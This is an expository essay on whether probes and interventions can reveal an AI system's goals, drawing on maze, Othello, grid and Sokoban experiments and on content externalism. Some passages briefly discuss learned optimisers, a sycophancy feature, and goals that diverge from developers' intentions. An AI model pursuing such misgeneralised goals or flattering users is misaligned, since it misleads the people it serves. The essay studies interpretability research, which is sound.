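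PlaNet, an agent from 2018, is one of the easier cases. It learns one model that estimates the current situation, one that predicts what each action will lead to, and one that predicts the reward. Before acting, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the totals to find better sequences. Ngo and colleagues say that it plans towards goals if its reward model has learned to robustly represent desirable outcomes. PlaNet also has the search and the explicit criterion that Hubinger and colleagues look for. But their concern was with *learned* optimisers, in which training produces the search, and PlaNet's programmers wrote its search.

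The definitions differ on networks that do something similar less explicitly. Our mouse's network might instead assign a number to every open square, starting with 0 at the cheese, then 1 for the squares next to it, and so on. The mouse always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. These numbers predict how soon the mouse could reach the cheese from each square, so the network plausibly meets the definition of Ngo and colleagues, which allows predictions and plans to be implicit in weights and activations. But the network never compares whole plans and has no separate criterion for scoring them, so it is doubtful that it meets the stricter definition.

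The broader definition is easier to meet but harder to test, because an implicit prediction could be almost anywhere in the network. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a researcher knows what to look for, but a network could pursue cheese competently in many mazes without meeting it.

It matters whether a model chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, because fixing one kind of failure can make another worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent like PlaNet whose reward model is systematically wrong. If its developers make it better at predicting the effects of its actions, it will blunder less in unfamiliar environments but pursue the wrong outcome more effectively.

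### Finding a cheese direction

A researcher looking for a represented goal first needs to establish that a state represents anything. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria drawn from philosophers of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

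Suppose one layer of the mouse's network outputs just two numbers. They are (2, 5) when the cheese is in the left half of the maze and (−2, 5) when it is in the right half. The second number is high when the way ahead is open. If we plot these pairs as points, they differ only along the horizontal axis, which researchers would call a "cheese direction". In a real layer with thousands of numbers, such a direction usually involves many of them.

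**Information.** A researcher can test for information with a *probe*. She runs the network on many mazes, records the activations and labels each record "left" or "right". She trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, and then tests it on mazes that it hasn't seen. The classifier never sees the maze, so if it succeeds, the activations must carry information about where the cheese is. In symbols, the information that activations h carry about a property Z is

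I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. If the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 90%. Its average error, measured as cross-entropy, is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

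The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than this, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the cheese. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a smaller error. So a successful probe shows that information is present, but a probe can fail even when the information is there. *DirectProbe* (2021) adds that a probe's results depend partly on which kind of classifier the researcher chooses and how she trains it.

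In the mazes that the mouse trained on, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Its side of the maze (Z, left or right) never varied, so the entropy H(Z) is 0 and no activation in those mazes can carry information about Z. The researcher has to move the cheese before she can use a probe. If she moves only yellow cheese, she still can't tell whether she has found a direction in activation space that represents cheese or one that represents yellow.

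**Use.** The network might carry information about the cheese without using it. To test this, a researcher makes an *intervention*, changing the activations and observing the effect on behaviour. In our example, she could set the first number to 0, which turns both (2, 5) and (−2, 5) into (0, 5). If the mouse now reaches the cheese less often, the network was using the information.

Harding puts two conditions on such an intervention. It must make the property harder to read for *every* successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the rest of the network reads it. If g is such a probe and a is the intervention, the condition is

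H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

which means that the probe becomes less certain. The intervention must also leave other information alone. If the researcher had set both numbers to 0, the mouse might have missed the cheese because it kept walking into walls. Harding accepts that nobody can fully meet these conditions in practice, since one would have to check every probe and every other property.

**Misrepresentation.** Suppose there is white cheese on the left and a yellow ball on the right, the activations are (−2, 5), and the mouse goes right. The researcher changes the −2 to 2, and the mouse goes left and finds the cheese. By Harding's test, the original state misrepresented the position of the cheese, because correcting it improved the mouse's performance. But a colleague could say that the state correctly represented the position of the yellow thing until the researcher changed it. The intervention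 can't show which of them is correct, because the answer depends on what fixes the state's content.

Philosophers disagree about whether the last criterion, misrepresentation, belongs on the list. Harding includes it because representation is supposed to explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out. Chalmers regards the criterion as a requirement on a good theory of content, not as something that helps determine a state's content. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some definitions of information rule out error. Under Fred Dretske's definition, for example, a state can carry the information that the cheese is on the left only if the cheese is on the left. Allowing for error requires a looser definition, such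 as the statistical one above.

### From information to belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set a higher standard, because they want to know when a state inside a language model is similar enough to a belief. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Requirement | What it means for a belief | What it would mean for the cheese direction |
|---|---|---|
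| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | It says "left" when the cheese is plainly on the left |
| Coherence | Its answers fit together and don't depend on wording | It gives the same answer when the same maze has thicker walls, and never says both "left" and "right" |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works for many subjects | The same direction works in small mazes, large mazes and mazes with a different background |
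| Use | The model relies on it as one relies on a belief | Reversing it sends a cheese-seeking mouse the wrong way |

None of these is sufficient alone. Other researchers had trained probes to distinguish true sentences from false ones, and the probes were very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested these probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had found something other than truth that coincided with it in the original sentences. Coherence is similarly too weak, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as "this is true".

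They admit that uniformity is partly for our benefit. A model might track the truth differently from one subject to the next. It would still have beliefs in some sense, but a researcher who had learned how it tracks the truth about cities couldn't use that to find out what it believed about job applicants.

Their account of use also shows why knowing a model's beliefs isn't enough to know its goals. Acquiring more true beliefs should make a model better at whatever it is doing, whether its goal is to tell the truth or to deceive. A researcher who had found all its beliefs could still be unable to tell which of the two goals it had.

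These requirements don't carry over directly to goals, because a goal doesn't have to be accurate. A mouse still at the entrance of a maze is mistaken if it believes it is at the cheese, but not if it wants to be there. The other three requirements have rough counterparts. A state that represents the goal of reaching cheese should influence choices in many different mazes, stay the same when someone redraws the same maze, and combine with what the mouse knows about the walls to produce a route.

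### One content, several attitudes

Chalmers points out that a researcher who finds a proposition in a model still has to ask whether the model believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it. An AI system might represent the members of some group being refused loans either as a fact about the world or as an aim. The content is the same in both cases, but a bank using the system would need to know which it was.

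The mouse can have several attitudes to the content "the cheese is on the left":

| Attitude | What would normally produce it | What it would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Seeing the cheese on the left | Going left if the mouse wants cheese, and right if it wants to avoid cheese |
| Goal | Training that rewarded the mouse for getting cheese to the left side | Pushing the cheese to the left |
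| Supposition | Considering what to do if the cheese were there | Working out a route, but not yet moving |

A probe trained on the words "cheese" and "left" might respond both to a belief that the cheese is on the left and to a goal of going left. An intervention helps, but can also mislead. Suppose a researcher reverses the cheese direction while the cheese is on the right, and the mouse goes left. She may have given it a false belief about where the cheese is without changing its desire for cheese, or she may have changed where it wants to go. The first few moves are the same either way. If she changed a belief and then stops interfering, the mouse should turn round when it sees no cheese on the left, but if she changed its destination, it should stay there. She could also train the mouse to press a button that shows where the cheese is. A changed belief should affect both the button press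 and the route, while a changed destination should affect only the route.

Chalmers says that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals without independent information about what the goals are. A researcher training a probe for the position of the cheese can label each maze by looking at it, but to train one for the mouse's goal, she would have to label each record with the mouse's goal at the time, which is what she is trying to find out. She could use the goal stated in the model's instructions as the label, but the probe might then learn to detect the instruction, whether or not the model had adopted the goal.

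Methods that find features without labels have a related problem. Chalmers discusses one that found a "sycophancy" feature in a language model, which is active when the model flatters someone. The model may have the goal of flattering people, or the feature may only mark a tendency in how it behaves, since people can be sycophantic without that goal or even the concept of sycophancy. To count as a goal, an internal state should do what a desire does. Chalmers says, roughly, that a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. An experimenter can test for this by changing what the model believes and checking whether its actions change to serve the same end.

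### A thousand small classifiers

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a model's internals can reveal its goals. Their main argument is *multiple realisability*, the idea that very different mechanisms can do the same job. Two systems that pursue cheese may have nothing in common internally, and even a single system may pursue it by several different algorithms. A probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in one system would then not help detect it in another.

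Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points by which of two clouds they came from, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. The tasks were easy enough that training was bound to succeed. They then used probes to try to identify, from each network's raw weights, which task it had learned. With enough networks to give a meaningful result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the networks, and that for most problems, most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

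The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. In a network with more than one layer, different weights can compute the same thing. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b, where one task requires the product ab to be 6 and another requires it to be −6. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both solve the first task, and (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both solve the second. The weights for each task average to (0, 0), and no linear probe that reads a and b can separate the two groups, although multiplying a by b separates them immediately. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply two numbers, but with more layers and units it would have to learn much more complicated combinations, and 1,000 examples might not be enough. The units in a layer of 10 can also be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders without changing what the network does.

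A simpler way to find out which task a network has learned is to run it on points from both tasks. If it sorts one set well and the other badly, its weights did determine which task it learned, and the probe failed to extract that information. If it sorts both equally well, there may be no difference in what it learned for a probe to find.

It is also doubtful that these networks had goals. They sorted points and didn't choose actions to bring anything about, so they wouldn't meet either definition above. Researchers who look for representations also usually probe the *activations* of one network as it handles different inputs, so they don't need the cheese direction in one mouse to resemble the one in another.

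The objection is stronger against a more ambitious project, which some researchers have hoped to carry out, of training a general detector of goal-directedness on one collection of models and then applying it to new ones. If different models pursue goals in different ways, the detector could fail on a new model, and its users would have no labels with which to notice. It could also fail within one model if that model uses different mechanisms in familiar and unfamiliar situations, which is one of the failures that Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is meant to catch.

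### A world model is not a goal

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must have learned a model of its environment if it can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. This result seems more general than anything a probe could show. The more goals the agent can achieve, and the less often it fails, the more accurate its model must be. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only look one step ahead.

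The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a mouse can push a sticky door, and we want to know how likely it thinks the door is to open. We offer it two tasks, and its first move commits it to one of them. Both require pushing the door 100 times. The mouse succeeds at the first task if the door opens more than k times, and at the second if it opens k times or fewer. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, a competent mouse will choose the first task when k is 10 and the second when k is 50. It will switch when k is near 30, so we can infer that its policy reflects a probability of about 0.3.

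This shows that the agent's behaviour contains accurate information about how the world works, but not that the agent represents a goal of its own. In the theorem, the experimenter gives the agent a new goal each time. A model of the world also predicts the result of each action without specifying which result the agent prefers. A mouse that loves cheese and a mouse that avoids it could both know that the door opens 30% of the time.

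The proof uses only the agent's policy, so it doesn't show what form the model takes inside the agent. A giant table listing the right move for every situation and every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as any planner would. Like Block's machine, it would have no separate state that stood for the door. The theorem gives researchers reason to expect that a competent general agent has information about the consequences of its actions. They would still need probes and interventions to find out where that information is, whether the agent uses it to plan, and what it plans for.

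### Progress in place of a goal

El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found that the brains of mice encode *progress* towards a goal as part of a general structure that different tasks share. A cell that encodes progress might be active whenever the mouse was about halfway to its next reward, regardless of the distance or its location in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard, who cite the study, take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, and that people who search AI systems for representations of specific goals may not find them.

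The finding does show that a search for a "cheese" state could miss an important signal. A progress signal might pass a test of whether the mouse uses it, since a mouse without it could stop too early or run past the reward. But the signal would carry no information about where the reward was, so a probe for the cheese's position would not detect it.

However, a progress signal alone isn't enough to guide a mouse to a reward. At a junction with one reward to the left and another to the right, "halfway there" is the same whichever reward the mouse is heading for, so something else has to determine which way it turns. That could be a memory of where the reward is, in which case the goal may be represented after all, in a different part of the brain. It could also be a smell that gets stronger to the left. To follow a smell, the mouse needs to register only whether the last step made it stronger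 or weaker, so it need not represent the location of the cheese.

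## What experiments on model internals have found

Several research groups have used probes and interventions to study networks that navigate grids or play board games. They usually looked first for the categories people use to describe the task, such as walls and open squares, or black and white discs. The networks often used coarser or different categories. In some experiments, the difference affected what the network did next. In others, knowing about the difference would not have helped an observer predict the network's moves.

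### A blurred map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues also studied the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that had picked up useless keys, as it crossed grids that contained no keys. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like. Before each move, the model wrote out some reasoning. The researchers recorded its activations just before and just after this reasoning, and trained a probe on them. Given the activations and the coordinates of one square, the probe predicts whether that square holds a wall, the goal, the model's own marker or nothing. They ran the probe on every square to produce a complete map, which they could compare with the real grid.

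Arghal and colleagues give these results for activations from before the reasoning:

| Grid | Squares labelled correctly | Goal placed on exactly the right square | Squares labelled "goal" that were the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 72% | 80% | 30% |
| 9 by 9 | 69% | 52% | 18% |
| 11 by 11 | 75% | 37% | 15% |
| 13 by 13 | 71% | 40% | 9% |
| 15 by 15 | 69% | 20% | 7% |

The probe nearly always labelled the real goal square as the goal, but it also gave that label to neighbouring squares. In the largest grids, it labelled about 12 squares as the goal for each real one. The square it rated most probable was, on average, less than two steps from the goal. Two random squares inside a 15-by-15 grid are about 8.6 steps apart, so the probe located the goal imprecisely but much better than chance. It was worse at identifying walls, missing between 17% and 33% of them.

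The figures for whole maps are harder to judge. In the prompt's example grids, walls run all the way round the edge. If the test grids have the same border, a probe could label the border squares correctly from their coordinates alone. These squares make up 49% of a 7-by-7 grid and 25% of a 15-by-15 one. Training the same probe on coordinates alone would help show how much the activations contribute. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, never got more than 39% of the squares right.

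The result also depends on whether the activations are taken before or after the model reasons. After reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A decoder trained to predict the next ten moves got the first one right 41.5% of the time from the earlier activations and 66.5% from the later ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five moves together, which the decoder got right 7.3% of the time. Guessing each move separately would succeed 0.1% of the time, but a decoder could beat that just by learning that routes tend to continue in the same direction. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the layout of the grid and towards the choice of the next move.

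### Wrong moves and wrong maps

A model could make a wrong move because its internal map is inaccurate. If the goal is two squares to the right but the model's map puts it directly above, going up is the best move on that map, even though it is a mistake on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases by working out the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial fraction of the model's failures.

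To interpret that figure, we need to know how often a wrong move would fit a map unrelated to the model. On an open grid, two of the four moves are usually best, so any given move would fit a map with a randomly placed goal about half the time. In a corridor, only one move is best, so the chance rate would be 25% if all four moves were equally likely. If the model seldom walks into walls, the rate would be about 50%, because the model is then choosing only between going forwards and going back. A chance rate anywhere between 25% and 50% is therefore plausible.

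The 57.9% is an average over the five grid sizes. Sorted by how much wall the grids contained, the results are further apart:

| Amount of wall (0 is open, 1 is a maze without loops) | Moves wrong on the real grid | Share of these that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 12.7% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 48% |
| 1.0 | 33.4% | 37% |

The decoded maps account for many more of the model's wrong moves than chance would in fairly open grids, but they may do no better than chance in the most maze-like grids, where the model made the most mistakes.

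Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse comparison, how many of the moves that look wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. For 1,000 moves on 15-by-15 grids, their percentages imply that about 213 were wrong on the real grid, of which 128 were right on the decoded map. About 215 were wrong on the decoded map, of which 131 were right on the real grid. Each map therefore accounts for about as many of the moves that are wrong on the other. On 7-by-7 grids, the real grid accounts for much more, since 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, while 48% of those that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

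This means that we can't treat the decoded map as a faithful copy of the one the model uses. The model may still choose its moves using an imprecise map, because the probe makes errors of its own, and the real grid may resemble the model's map more closely than the probe's reconstruction does. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for uncertainty by considering up to ten possible positions for the goal and the agent, the decoded maps fitted the model's moves better than the real grid did. However, adding any extra positions makes more moves count as right. A fairer control would take the real grid, shift the goal and the agent at random by as much as the probe typically misplaces them, and count how many wrong moves become right. If the decoded maps did better than these randomly shifted grids, that would be evidence that they reflect something about the model.

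### Reading without steering

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the probe decodes. They ran the model on two 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them in all layers at once did change it, but only at the part of the prompt that describes the grid or just before the model's answer.

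The success with all layers is weak evidence that the model uses the map. Replacing every layer's activations for the part of the prompt that describes the grid gives the rest of the model almost exactly what it would have received from a different prompt, and we already knew that a different grid leads to a different move. The failures show that no single layer tested held a map that Arghal and colleagues could edit to redirect the model. They think the information is probably spread across layers. The decoded map therefore meets Harding's first requirement for a representation, that it carry information, but they haven't shown that it meets the second, that the model use it.

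The map also couldn't have shown the model's attraction to useless keys, because the probe had no label for a key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't always override this association.

### Positions that share the same legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report evidence in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the task a network trains on can make it more likely to treat different situations as the same. In their simplest example, an agent on a line of five squares can move left, move right or stay put. The network is given only lists of moves and learns to predict the next one. The agent can't move left from square 1 or right from square 5, but squares 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves. Predicting the next move therefore only requires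 information about whether the agent is at an end, and which one, although predicting later moves requires its exact square.

To find out how the network groups these squares, they gave it a new task and very few examples:

1. Label each square 0 or 1 by tossing a coin.
2. Train the network a little further on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the square where the agent ends up.
3. Ask the network to label other lists.
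4. Repeat with 100 different sets of coin tosses.

If the network groups lists by the exact square, two lists that end on the same square should always get the same label, and two that end on different squares should get different labels about half the time. If it merges squares 2, 3 and 4, lists that end on those squares will tend to share a label even when the coin tosses gave the squares different ones. For pairs of lists that end on different squares, the score is

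D = 1 − P(same label | different squares),

which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get.

They applied the same method to Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs are flipped to the player's colour. Different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves. Networks of five designs learned to predict moves from lists of earlier ones, and more than 99% of their top predictions were legal. But a transformer, the design behind most language models, scored only 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 at telling apart boards with different ones. The other four designs showed the same pattern.

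Training the transformer to predict moves seems to have made it more likely to treat different boards as the same. Its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 before training to 0.62 afterwards, while its score for treating identical boards alike stayed at about 0.7. In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board.

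The networks had kept at least some information about the differences between boards. In a separate test of which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained to predict moves got 96% right, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. The networks tend to merge boards when they generalise from a few examples. The Othello test used only positions from the first ten moves of a game, and the method can only check groupings that somebody has thought of.

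This tendency could affect which goal an agent learns. Suppose a developer used a handful of examples to train the agent on the line to stop at square 3. If the network merges the middle squares, the agent may stop just as readily at square 2 or 4. The network would then have learned something closer to "stop away from the ends" than to the developer's description of the goal, "stop at square 3".

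Vafa and colleagues found a different kind of failure in a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, which predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They trained it further to predict the force of gravity on a planet, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, this force depends on the two bodies' masses and the distance between them. The best formula for the transformer's answers was nonsensical and changed with each of the five samples they tried. The same search found the right law every time when applied to a simple model that was given the masses, positions and velocities. Someone who had seen only the transformer's predicted orbits could reasonably have concluded that it had learned gravity.

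### Black and white, or mine and yours

An earlier series of experiments on Othello showed that a network can represent all the distinctions people care about, but in a different way than people do. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games. It saw each game only as a list of the squares played, without the board, colours or rules, and learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%. They then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while more flexible probes, which can combine activations in complicated ways, were wrong on as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

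The following year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% for linear probes on the same network with the labels "black", "white" and "empty".

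A little arithmetic shows why the labels made such a difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t.

A linear probe can read m but can't multiply it by t. "Mine" means black on half the turns and white on the other half, so m alone gives no information about a disc's colour. The probe can still identify empty squares. About 53% of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that identified these and picked a colour at random for every disc would be right on about 53% + ½ × 47% ≈ 76% of squares. That is close to what the linear black-and-white probes achieved.

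Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that the labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task better than "black" and "white", because the rule for a legal move depends only on which discs are the player's own. People see black and white because the discs keep their colours when the turn changes. The network had to predict moves for both sides, and it could apply the same rule every time by swapping the labels each turn.

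Interventions worked with both descriptions of the board, by colour and by "mine" or "yours". Li and colleagues altered the network's activations until their probe reported a disc of the other colour, then checked whether the predicted moves became the legal ones for the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors against the altered board without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Nanda and colleagues reduced this to 0.10 by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. Because both methods worked, a successful intervention doesn't show which description is closer to the one the network uses. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that researchers can read and change the network's representation of the board much more simply in those terms, and that some parts of the network attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

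Even the better vocabulary doesn't describe everything the network does. From about halfway through the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has a shortcut, because few squares are empty late in the game and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, so it was using the board too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained transformer models and asked whether they recover the board's layout up to isomorphism, which is a relabelling that preserves how the squares are related. This standard is sensible because "black" and "white" are only one way to label the discs.

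The network learned to make legal moves, not to win, so these experiments don't reveal a goal. But they suggest how a model's goal could differ from a developer's description of it. Suppose a developer trained the network further to choose moves only for black, and rewarded it for finishing with more black discs. "Get more black discs" and "get more of my discs" would describe its play equally well. If its activations represent discs as "mine" and "yours", the second goal may be easier to learn. The developer could test which goal it had learned by having it play white, where the two goals favour different moves.

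### Boards that no game can reach

In one respect, the Othello network learned something more general than its training required. Li and colleagues trained a version without the games that begin with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. It still predicted legal moves with an error rate of 0.02%. It can't have memorised the missing games, although Li and colleagues note that some of the same boards can also arise from other openings.

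Some of the boards that the experimenters created by editing the network's activations can't arise from any sequence of legal moves, yet the network mostly predicted moves that would be legal on them. Its ordinary play could be described as continuing games like the ones it trained on, or as choosing a move that the rules allow on the current board. These descriptions predict the same moves in any real game, so no list of legal moves could distinguish them. They differ on the impossible boards, where the results favoured the second, broader description, at least when the experimenters changed a single square.

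### Redirecting the maze network

The maze network that went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner allowed a more direct search for a goal. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and both the straight-line and path distances from the cheese to the square where the routes divide. The straight-line distance to that square mattered even between mazes where the path was equally long, so the network seems to have responded to how close the cheese looked in the image, and not only to how far the mouse had to walk.

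About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. By inspecting them, Mini and colleagues found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the network's preferred move at the dividing square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's choices mainly through the position of the cheese, though other features of the maze also have some influence.

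They could also redirect the network by raising just one of its 32,768 activations at that point. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But some places were much harder to send it to than others, especially those far from the route to the top-right corner. To measure this, Mini and colleagues used the average probability of each step along the direct route to the target,

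(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network takes the i-th step correctly. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The difference is larger than it looks, because the probabilities multiply. For a route of ten steps, 0.647 per step gives a 1.3% chance of following the route exactly, and 0.695 gives 2.6%. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

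Some of Mini and colleagues' evidence suggests that the channels they call goal representations register where the cheese is, not that the network wants it. They recorded the difference that cheese makes to the activations in a maze and subtracted it while the network was running. This made the network less likely to go for the cheese, as weakening a desire would. But the subtraction often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing cheese at that spot, and adding the difference a second time didn't make the network more likely to go for it. If the difference measured how much the network wanted cheese, one might have expected adding more of it to increase cheese-seeking, unless the desire was already as strong as it could get.

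Something else in the network must determine whether it tends to move toward cheese. To find the goal itself, a researcher would have to study how later layers turn the cheese's position into a move, and why the network sometimes goes to the corner instead.

### Plans in Sokoban

A plan is another internal state that might be mistaken for a goal. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play without any built-in model of how its actions change the warehouse. They found that its internal states encode concepts useful for planning, that it uses these concepts to form plans, and that they could steer the agent by altering those plans. They describe this as the first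 evidence from inside such an agent that it can learn to plan. Arghal and colleagues cite this result alongside *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, as a sign that forward planning is not confined to language models.

This goes beyond the cheese channels, because a plan concerns what the agent will do as well as where things are. But steering an agent by editing its plan doesn't identify what the plan is for. Suppose an experimenter edits a plan so that the agent expects to push a box up instead of left, and then blocks the upward route. If the agent finds another way to put the box on a marked square, it is probably pursuing that result. If it keeps trying to push the box up, the edited state may have been only an instruction to move in a certain direction.

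### Which mismatches mattered

Whether a mismatch between a network's categories and ours leads to wrong predictions depends on what we want to predict. Thinking of the pieces as black and white would not have led anyone to mispredict the Othello network's next move, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate the colours into "mine" and "yours". Merging boards was also harmless for predicting legal moves. It became a problem when experimenters gave the networks a new task with only a few examples to learn from. The same is true of the network that predicted orbits but not forces.

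The language model's blurred map is an intermediate case. The description "it takes the shortest route to the goal" correctly predicted 97% of the model's moves on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. The blur may explain some of the exceptions, though the evidence is strongest in open grids, where exceptions were few. When Arghal and colleagues reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, the model did about as well as before. An observer could therefore ignore the grid's orientation but would still need to know whether it contained a key.

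For the maze network, "it goes for the cheese" gave the wrong destination in 29% of the mazes where the network had to choose, and a more detailed account of how it perceives cheese would not have corrected this. The three distances predicted its choices better, and they can be measured without examining the network's internals. Mini and colleagues could redirect the network through its cheese-tracking channels, but they used the distances to predict when it was likely to ignore the cheese.

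## How environment and training history can fix what a goal is about

A state that responds to yellow patches and steers the mouse towards them could be about cheese or about yellow things, since in training every yellow patch was cheese. According to *content externalism*, what a belief or goal is about depends partly on the agent's surroundings, history or community. If that is right, studying the network further may not settle whether the state is about cheese or yellow things. The view has older roots, but philosophers now associate it mainly with two thought experiments from the 1970s about human duplicates.

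### Water and arthritis

Hilary Putnam described the Twin Earth thought experiment in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* retells it, Twin Earth is just like our planet, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, is a different chemical that Putnam called XYZ. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. A woman on Earth says "Water is wet", and her exact duplicate on Twin Earth says the same. The first woman's sentence is true because H₂O is wet, and her twin's is true because XYZ is wet. Putnam concluded that the two sentences differ in meaning, although everything in the two women's heads is the same.

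Tyler Burge's 1979 thought experiment varies the community instead of the chemistry. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, but he also believes he has it in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge held that this belief is still about arthritis, because doctors in the man's community know what the word covers and he would accept their correction. In a second case, the man has the same body, experiences and habits, but lives among people who use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. His belief would then be true and would be about that wider range, even though nothing inside him would be different.

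Some philosophers reject these conclusions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports Eddy Zemach's objection that pointing at the local liquid in 1750 would not have singled out H₂O, so Putnam had just stipulated that "water" meant H₂O. Tim Crane argued that Larry has the same dispositions in both communities and therefore the same concept, the wider one. Experimental philosophers have also found that people's intuitions about such cases vary. These doubts also apply to any argument about goals that starts from these cases.

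### From beliefs to goals

Putnam's story was about the meanings of words. Burge and Colin McGinn pointed out that the reasoning extends to what people believe and desire. For goals, one can set it out like this:

1. Goals are different if different outcomes would achieve them.
2. Getting H₂O would achieve Ann's goal of getting water, and getting XYZ would not. For her twin, it is the other way round.
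3. Ann and her twin are identical inside.
4. So two internally identical agents can have different goals.
5. An inspection of internals alone must give the same result for two internally identical agents.
6. So inspecting an agent's internals can't by itself settle what it wants.

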